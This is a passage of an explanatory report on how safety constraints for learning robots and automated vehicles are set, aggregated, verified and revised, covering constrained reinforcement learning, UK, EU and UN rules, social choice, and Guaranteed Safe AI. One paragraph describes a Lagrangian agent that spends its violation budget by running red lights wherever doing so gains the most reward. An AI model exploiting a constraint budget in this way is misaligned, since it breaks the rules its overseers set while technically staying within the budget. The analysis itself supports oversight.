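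The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Early trials in Britain will be too small to show whether vehicles meet a target, some police forces' collision records are unreliable, and collision statistics are available only after the vehicles are on the road. The hospital would face the same problem on a smaller scale. If its limit were one collision per 1,000 trips, the hospital would need to see about 3,000 trips in a row without a collision to be 95% confident that the robot met it.

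Driving examiners' judgments may make it possible to measure the standard without such a target. Two British agencies have adapted the examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering comparing automated vehicles with drivers good enough to enter examiner training. Examiners could also mark recorded or imagined driving as acceptable or unacceptable, and an algorithm such as RLSF could learn a cost from their marks. "Careful and competent" would then mean whatever those examiners accept, including driving with faults they overlook.

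The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. In October, the trade body techUK wrote in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the department would analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect. The organisation supports the choice of behaviours over numerical targets, but asks for more guidance and for judgements that take context into account.

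A UN body adopted Regulation No. 185 on automated driving in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). UN News (2026) reports that automated driving must match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver, and that manufacturers need audited safety management and continuous monitoring. A parallel draft for a global technical regulation relies on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough. The draft contains no single performance threshold that a designer could use as the constraint budget.

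### Risk management under EU law

The EU AI Act imposes duties on the providers of high-risk systems, which include some AI safety components in regulated products. Whether the hospital robot's software counts as high-risk depends on the product law that applies to the robot. Under Article 9, the provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must repeat this process throughout the system's life and consider the effects on children and other vulnerable groups.

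Two of these duties come close to requiring a CMDP. The provider has to make sure the remaining risk is acceptable, and has to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined beforehand. A CMDP's cost function is such a metric, and its budget is such a threshold. The Act doesn't specify what the metric should count or how high the threshold may be.

Harmonised standards are meant to supply more detail, and authorities presume that a provider who follows them complies with the parts of the Act they cover. But a general standard for AI risk management has to apply to recruitment software as well as robots, so it is unlikely to contain a passing distance in metres. Such numbers are more likely to come from product standards or the provider's own risk assessment.

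These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *The National Law Review*. The European Commission had proposed a delay because the standards were late.

The EU's Machinery Regulation is due to apply sooner, from 20 January 2027, and is more directly relevant to a robot that learns. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning. A cost head seems to fit that description if the robot retrains it on new trips and relies on it to avoid people. It is less clear whether the wording covers a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

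The Regulation also requires that such a system never take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space. Engineers can check this limit against a map. Another requirement covers the psychological stress of sharing a space with a machine. This would include a patient's fear of the robot, a harm that contact limits do not address, but the Regulation gives no unit for measuring it.

### What a cost function leaves out

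The seventh British draft principle includes being considerate around pedestrians, children, older adults and disabled people. Clinch and Chamberlayne object in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that this wording seems weaker than the careful and competent standard. A designer faces a different problem, because a precise cost can fail to measure consideration. A cost for every second within 1.5 metres of a pedestrian, for example, would treat a car that waits patiently beside a slow walker as worse than one that sounds its horn from 2 metres away.

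A cost function can easily omit a rule's exceptions. Britain's Highway Code forbids drivers to cross a solid white line on their side of the road, but allows it, if necessary and safe, to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less. A cost of 1 for each crossing would leave the car stuck behind the cyclist or make it use up its cost budget on a lawful manoeuvre. To include the exception, the cost function needs the cyclist's speed, so an error in the predicted speed can make it classify a legal manoeuvre as illegal, or the reverse. Similarly, the eighth draft principle requires vehicles to respond to instructions from emergency services, but a simple red-light cost would penalise a car for obeying a police officer who waves it through.

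The law may also protect a particular group or person, while an expected cost averages over everyone. Under the sixth draft principle, vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. Suppose a fleet cuts yearly injuries from 100 to 60, but injuries to cyclists rise from 10 to 15. The change would be acceptable under a budget on total injuries. To limit the risk to cyclists as well, the designer could give each group its own budget.

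Someone still has to list the groups and decide what increase counts as disproportionate. Even separate budgets for each group don't cover duties to individuals. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a hospital has to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. If a deaf patient can't hear the robot coming, the hospital may still owe her an adjustment even when the average cost for all deaf patients is low. The robot may need a constraint that applies to her alone, and it would have to recognise her to apply it, which raises a privacy question.

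A budget also permits breaches. A car limited to running 0.01 red lights per trip on average can run one every 100 trips and still meet its constraint. The Automated Vehicles Act similarly counts a vehicle as travelling legally if the risk of a traffic infraction is acceptably low. But a careful driver who runs a red light every few years usually does so by mistake, whereas a Lagrangian agent would run the light where doing so gains the most reward, with the multiplier setting how much journey time an offence must save to be worthwhile. The Act's tolerance is therefore better suited to a test of the finished vehicle than to a training budget. In training, the red-light cost should have a budget of zero, plus only the allowance that the cost head's noise requires.

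### Proving compliance inside a world model

Regulators increasingly accept evidence from simulation. The new UN rules allow it if the virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News. A manufacturer might therefore want to use imagined rollouts to show that its vehicle obeys a rule.

In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to assess a world model in safety-critical use. Current benchmarks measure things such as visual quality, physical common sense in generated videos and success in simulated robot tasks. A model can score highly despite weak physical reasoning. Fei-Fei Li, a co-author, runs a company that builds world models, so the conclusion doesn't come only from sceptics of the technology.

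Zhang and colleagues are particularly concerned about using the same learned model to train a system and to test it. If the model underestimates how easily a car skids in rain, the car learns to drive too fast and still scores well in testing. Until better measurements exist, they recommend rigorous field tests in which independent evaluators also choose the test conditions. The brief reports no experiments, but the gaps that Shmueli and Shperberg measured between predicted and real cost support this concern.

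In *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) observes that operational assumptions, admissible behaviour and safety constraints often remain outside the world model. An accurate prediction doesn't establish whether the result is acceptable, or whether the conditions under which engineers judged it acceptable still hold.

SafeDreamer is a partial exception because its cost head is part of the world model. But the cost head learns only the rule's output, not the assumptions behind it. The speed-based cost for the hospital robot assumes braking of 1 m/s², which engineers might have measured on a dry floor. If a freshly mopped corridor halves the braking, the stopping distance from 1.2 m/s grows from 1.3 metres to 2.0. With a patient 1.6 metres away, the cost head can correctly predict zero cost under the written rule even though the robot can't stop in time.

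Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* proposes that anyone deploying such a system first show that its learned environment is valid for the intended use. It also calls for safe behaviour in conditions the model omits or gets wrong. For the hospital, this would mean measuring the stopping distance on wet floors too, adding floor condition to the cost function, and making the robot slow down whenever it can't tell whether the floor is dry.

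## Settling a constraint that people disagree about

Laws and standards mostly don't limit how many times a hospital robot may pass close to a patient. The hospital can't find the right limit by measurement, as it can find how far the robot slides on a wet floor, so people on the ward have to choose it, and they may disagree.

### Four questions behind one budget

An argument about the robot can concern four different questions, and each affects a different part of the constraint:

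| Question | Example of a disagreement | What the answer determines |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm? | A nurse counts only contact, but a patient also counts being startled | the cost function |
| How much is tolerable? | Both count close passes but accept different numbers | the budget |
| Who bears it? | A new route spares the staff but runs past the patients' rooms | whether each group has its own budget |
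| Who may decide? | The ward manager and the patients' council both claim the choice | whose answers count for the other three |

Some disputes turn out to be about facts. A patient may object because she thinks the robot needs three metres to stop, and showing her that it needs 1.3 may satisfy her. If she still objects, more data on braking won't settle the dispute.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the largest study of who should bear harm, was an online game about a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. Visitors had to choose whether the car stayed on course or swerved, and either choice would kill someone. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. The game collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

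The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old character's. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, so a single worldwide rule about age would fit some countries badly.

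The Moral Machine's players chose to take part, and many were young, male and college-educated, so they don't represent their countries. The game also forced them to choose between the two sides. When Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, added the option of treating both sides equally, most people wanted the car to ignore age, sex and status. A German government ethics commission had already ruled out such distinctions in 2017. The Moral Machine is therefore good evidence that views differ between countries, but weak evidence of what people want from a car. It is even weaker evidence of what they want from a hospital robot, whose budget concerns small risks over thousands of trips instead of a choice between certain deaths.

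### Three groups, three budgets

Suppose the patients would accept 1 close pass per shift, the nurses 5 and the pharmacy 10. Three simple rules for combining these limits give different budgets:

| Rule | Budget | Groups that accept it | Budget if the pharmacy claims 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 1 | all three | 1 |
| Median | 5 | nurses and pharmacy | 5 |
| Mean | 5.3 | pharmacy only | 15.3 |

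The mean exceeds the limits of two of the three groups, even though it looks like a compromise. It also rewards exaggeration, since the pharmacy can nearly triple the budget by claiming to accept 40 passes.

The median resists this. If each group prefers budgets closer to its own figure, the median, 5, beats every other number in a majority vote, and no group can move the result closer to its own figure by misreporting that figure. But the median doesn't account for who bears the harm. In this example, only the patients experience the close passes, and two other groups outvote them.

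The strictest rule protects the patients, but any group that answers zero can stop most deliveries or leave the robot with a budget that its noisy cost head can't meet. The rule makes most sense when a harm falls on people who can't avoid it, such as those confined to bed.

All three rules also assume that the groups count the same thing. If patients count every pass within 1.5 metres and the pharmacy counts only those within half a metre, their limits of 1 and 10 may be further apart than they look. The hospital has to agree on the cost function before combining the budgets.

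### Three popular demands that cannot all be met

Agreeing on several constraints at once is harder. Suppose the ward considers three demands: deliver within ten minutes, keep to a walking pace of 1.2 metres per second, and avoid the main corridor. The main corridor route is 720 metres long and the alternative is 1,080 metres. At walking pace, the robot covers the main route in ten minutes. The alternative takes 15 minutes at walking pace, or ten minutes at 1.8 metres per second. The robot can therefore meet any two of the demands, but not all three.

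| Group | Ten minutes | Walking pace | Avoid main corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | no | yes | yes |
| Nurses | yes | yes | no |
| Pharmacy | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Each group has a consistent view that the robot could satisfy. But each demand wins by two votes to one, and the robot cannot satisfy all the winning demands together.

Judgment aggregation is the study of how groups can combine yes-or-no views on connected questions. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that when people judge two propositions and whether both are true, no procedure can accept every consistent combination of individual views, count everyone equally, treat every proposition by the same rule, and always produce a complete and consistent result. Later work showed that majority voting is reliably consistent only if every contradictory set of propositions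 includes two that contradict each other. On the ward, the demands conflict only when all three are combined, so checking them in pairs would not reveal the contradiction.

If engineers entered all three demands as constraints anyway, no policy would satisfy them and at least one multiplier would keep rising, even with a perfect world model. The penalties would eventually outweigh the reward, and the robot would settle on a compromise that depends on the multipliers' step sizes and the units of each cost. Measuring lateness in seconds instead of minutes, for example, would give it far more weight without a vote by the ward. Before the ward votes on the demands, engineers can avoid this by searching imagined rollouts for a policy that meets all of them.

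The ward has several ways out, each with a price:

- It can vote on the demands in order and drop any that conflicts with an earlier decision. The last demand then loses, so whoever sets the order decides the outcome.
- It can require more than two-thirds support. If three demands each had that much support, at least one voter would have to accept all three, so an impossible list could never pass. Here, each demand has exactly two-thirds, so none passes and the robot has no constraint at all.
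- It can vote on complete packages instead of single demands. Each group then votes for its own package and the result is a tie.
- It can rotate the three packages, so that each demand is met on two trips out of three.

Rotation suits a CMDP well, because the designer can give each demand a budget of one violation in three trips, and a policy that chooses at random which demand to violate can meet all three budgets. The patients would still meet a fast robot on a third of its trips, and the ward would have to discuss whether this equal split is fair.

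### Experts, regulators and the public

One way to settle a disputed constraint is to let a regulator choose it. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that the highest tolerable yearly risk of death is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. It regards a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, whoever creates the risk has to reduce it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

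These figures account for who bears the harm, because the public's limit is ten times stricter than the workers'. A regulator can also apply the same standard to many industries, understands the injury data, and has to answer to courts and ministers. These are strong reasons to let experts set limits for collisions, but weaker reasons to let them set limits for close passes, because expertise in injuries doesn't show how much fear a patient should accept so that someone else's medicine arrives on time.

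Supporters of public participation want the affected people to answer such questions themselves. In the best-known experiment, which concerned a chatbot, Saffron Huang, Siddarth and others at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). Participants submitted 1,127 statements and voted on one another's, casting 38,252 votes in total. They did this on Polis, an online platform that finds groups of people who vote alike.

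The researchers kept the statements that had broad support across the opinion groups and rewrote them as principles. They then trained one language model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. The two sets of principles overlapped by roughly half. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

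The experiment shows that developers can turn public input into a working system without an obvious loss of ability. But the method selects statements on which people already agree. On the ward, "take extra care near frail patients" would probably be kept, while statements about whether to allow 1 close pass or 10 would be excluded. This kind of participation is therefore better for identifying what counts as harm than for setting a budget. The organisers also have considerable influence, because they choose the participants, remove unsuitable statements and write the final principles.

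### Choosing the voting rule on purpose

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers already combine people's views, often without examining how. They recommend using social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to settle who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that ordinary preference learning implicitly combines the preferences of people with different values using the Borda count. Under this rule, each option gets one point from each voter for every option that the voter ranks below it. This result is directly relevant to constraints learned from comparisons between clips of behaviour.

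Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer that the robot take a detour, and 40 prefer that it squeeze past. With only these two options, the detour wins by 60 points to 40. Now an engineer adds a third clip, in which the robot squeezes past slightly less smoothly. Everyone ranks it just below the original squeeze:

| Option | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 120 | 0 | 120 |
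| Squeeze past | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Squeeze past, less smoothly | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Squeezing past now wins, although nobody has changed their mind. A world model can produce thousands of near-identical clips, so the choice of clips could accidentally decide the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues point to voting rules that aren't affected by such near-duplicates.

They also consider building different systems for groups with different values. The hospital could do this for preferences that affect only one person, such as whether the robot speaks when it arrives. It can't do this for the robot's behavior in a shared corridor, where a nurse and a frightened patient meet the same robot at the same time. The hospital can use social choice theory to work out what each rule does in such a case, but someone still has to choose the rule.

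### Putting the specification in the open

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing a safety argument into three parts that outsiders can examine separately. The world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to check the system against the specification, and produces a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The specification should express society's criteria for risk, ideally chosen by "collective deliberation".

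SafeDreamer mixes the first two parts when it learns a cost head inside its world model, because nobody can read the definition of harm from the network's weights. Its version with a written cost rule is closer to the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues place specifications on a scale from none to a complete account of what people might want. A rule written in logic that uses neural networks to recognise certain concepts sits in the middle. "The chance of touching a patient is at most 1% per shift" would fit there if a network identified the patients.

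One proposal for self-driving cars is a rulebook, a set of rules with an order of priority. A rulebook could resolve the ward's list of demands, which can't all be met. If keeping to walking pace ranks first, avoiding the main corridor second and the ten-minute limit third, the robot takes the long route slowly and arrives late. Unlike a multiplier, which would trade these demands against one another, a strict ranking never gives up a higher rule for a lower one. People would still have to agree on the ranking.

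Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an explicit specification makes democratic oversight easier, because regulators and the public can challenge its assumptions. Two of the co-authors, Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, made the same case in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Ammann said that people could debate both the specification and the probability of failure they would accept, instead of leaving one research team to decide whether a system is safe enough. She added that democracy involves more than adding up fixed preferences, since people change their minds when they hear why their neighbours care about something. The rules for combining 1, 5 and 10 don't account for such changes, though a pharmacist who answered 10 might choose a different number after hearing a patient describe a close pass.

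### What the critics dispute

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the limits of mathematical proof in AI safety, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit". Its supporters still have to convince him that the world model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen.

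Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers formally checked the lander's software, but only for faults inside the program. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions. Dickson also argues that a proof of safety requires a full definition of harm, which may not exist for something like misinformation, since a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people.

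*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the original paper, argues that a model can be imprecise as long as its predictions are true. For the hospital, a model might predict only that a patient will be within two metres of her present position a second from now. If that is always right, a proof based on it holds in the real corridor too. Engineers can also monitor the robot and switch to a more cautious controller when events contradict the model.

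This caution meets the demand for exactness, but it can also block safe actions. In a forum discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a sceptic points out that a model which can't tell dangerous computer code from safe code would never let any code run. Likewise, a robot that assumes every patient might step in front of it would never pass anyone. A defender replies that the model needs to predict only the variables that matter for the specification. The sceptic doubts that this makes the job much easier, because almost anything in the world can influence those variables.

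Small errors also add up over a trip. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a guarantee over $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For a 150-second trip with a 0.1% chance of error per second, that probability is at least about 86%.

These critics object to the guarantees, not to public debate about risk, but their objections matter for that debate too. If the ward votes to accept a 1% chance of contact, the verifier can guarantee 1% only according to the model, and the public may find the model's assumptions much harder to question than the number. The case for writing the specification separately is stronger than the case for the guarantee, because a patient can read the rule and see that it doesn't cover being startled, even if nobody can prove that the robot obeys it.

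### ARIA's change of course

The main public attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director, and Ammann has since taken over. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

The programme has moved away from robots and other physical systems. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on checking powerful AI through a verified "gatekeeper" had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to general tools for mathematical modelling and proof. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications and shifted its demonstrations to cybersecurity, but let existing projects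 finish. Ammann still lists robots in human environments as a possible use.

ARIA has funded six teams from fields such as economics, law and philosophy to connect specifications with social values and governance. Ammann wants methods that help diverse groups deliberate about acceptable risk, and bargaining solutions that combine their preferences even when those preferences are only partly known. The plan describes these as open research problems, so the programme doesn't yet have a tested procedure that a hospital could use.

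### What a tighter budget costs

A debate about the budget goes better if people know what each option costs, and the Lagrange multiplier supplies part of the answer as the price of one less unit of cost. Suppose the robot makes 12 close passes per shift without any limit, and the reward counts minutes of delay. Engineers train it at several budgets and report the results:

| Budget per shift | Total added delay | Added delay for one less close pass |
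|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 1 | 36 minutes | 20 minutes |

The nurses and patients can now see that moving from 5 passes to 1 would delay medicines by 24 minutes in total. If the delay is spread over 20 deliveries, the nurses may decide they don't mind it. If most of it falls on one urgent drug, the patients may prefer a higher budget. Either group could change its position without giving up anything it cares about.

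But the multiplier can't choose between the budgets. It measures how much delay a close pass saves, while people disagree about how much delay to accept to avoid one. A rule such as "tighten the budget until the multiplier reaches 6 minutes" only makes that decision less visible, because someone still has to choose the 6 minutes. The multiplier also leaves out anything missing from the reward, such as a patient's fear, and it doesn't show that one person gets the medicine sooner while another has the close pass. If the cost head misses some close passes, the multiplier will be wrong too, so engineers should check the table against real trips before showing it to the ward.

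### Changing the constraint after deployment

A budget that suited the ward in January may be wrong by June. The ward may have frailer patients, near-miss reports may reveal a harm that nobody had listed, or the delays may be worse than the table predicted. Ammann raises the question of which institutions can keep such systems accountable and open to challenge once they are in use, but leaves the answer to further research. For the hospital, a reasonable division of powers would be:

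| Change | Who makes it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the robot or tighten a limit for two days | any nurse | one worrying event |
| Correct the world model or the multiplier's settings | engineers | a gap between predicted and real cost, or between cost and budget |
| Add a harm to the cost function | a committee that includes patients | near misses, complaints or a replayed incident |
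| Loosen a budget | the body that set it | harm records for the whole period, and the delay the budget causes |

Tightening a constraint needs less evidence than relaxing it because a mistaken relaxation may injure someone, while a mistaken restriction usually causes a delay. But late medicine can injure people too, so the nurse's restriction should expire unless the committee confirms it.

Engineers should not be able to loosen the budget on their own. If the robot averages 5.4 close passes against a limit of 5, raising the limit to 6 removes the violation from the log without changing anything on the ward. After a few such adjustments, the budget describes what the robot already does instead of limiting it. Diane Vaughan called a similar process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of how NASA came to accept damage to the space shuttle's seals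 as routine before the accident.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it has to pass verification again or move to a safe mode. The hospital could likewise have the budget's limit expire after six months unless the ward renewed it. Those who wanted to keep the limit would then have to defend it with current evidence, and patients who arrived after the first vote would get a say. If the limit expired, the robot would fall back to a stricter one, so that nobody could loosen the constraint by failing to hold the renewal meeting.

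The work required depends on what is being changed. A policy trained with the budget as an input, as in Sauté RL, can follow a new budget within its training range immediately, but most other policies need retraining. To add a new harm to the cost function, engineers must relabel the recorded trips, retrain the cost head and repeat the safety tests. The EU AI Act makes some changes easier for systems that continue to learn, because changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The hospital could therefore agree in advance on a range within which the ward may change the budget, and send any change outside that range back for a full review.
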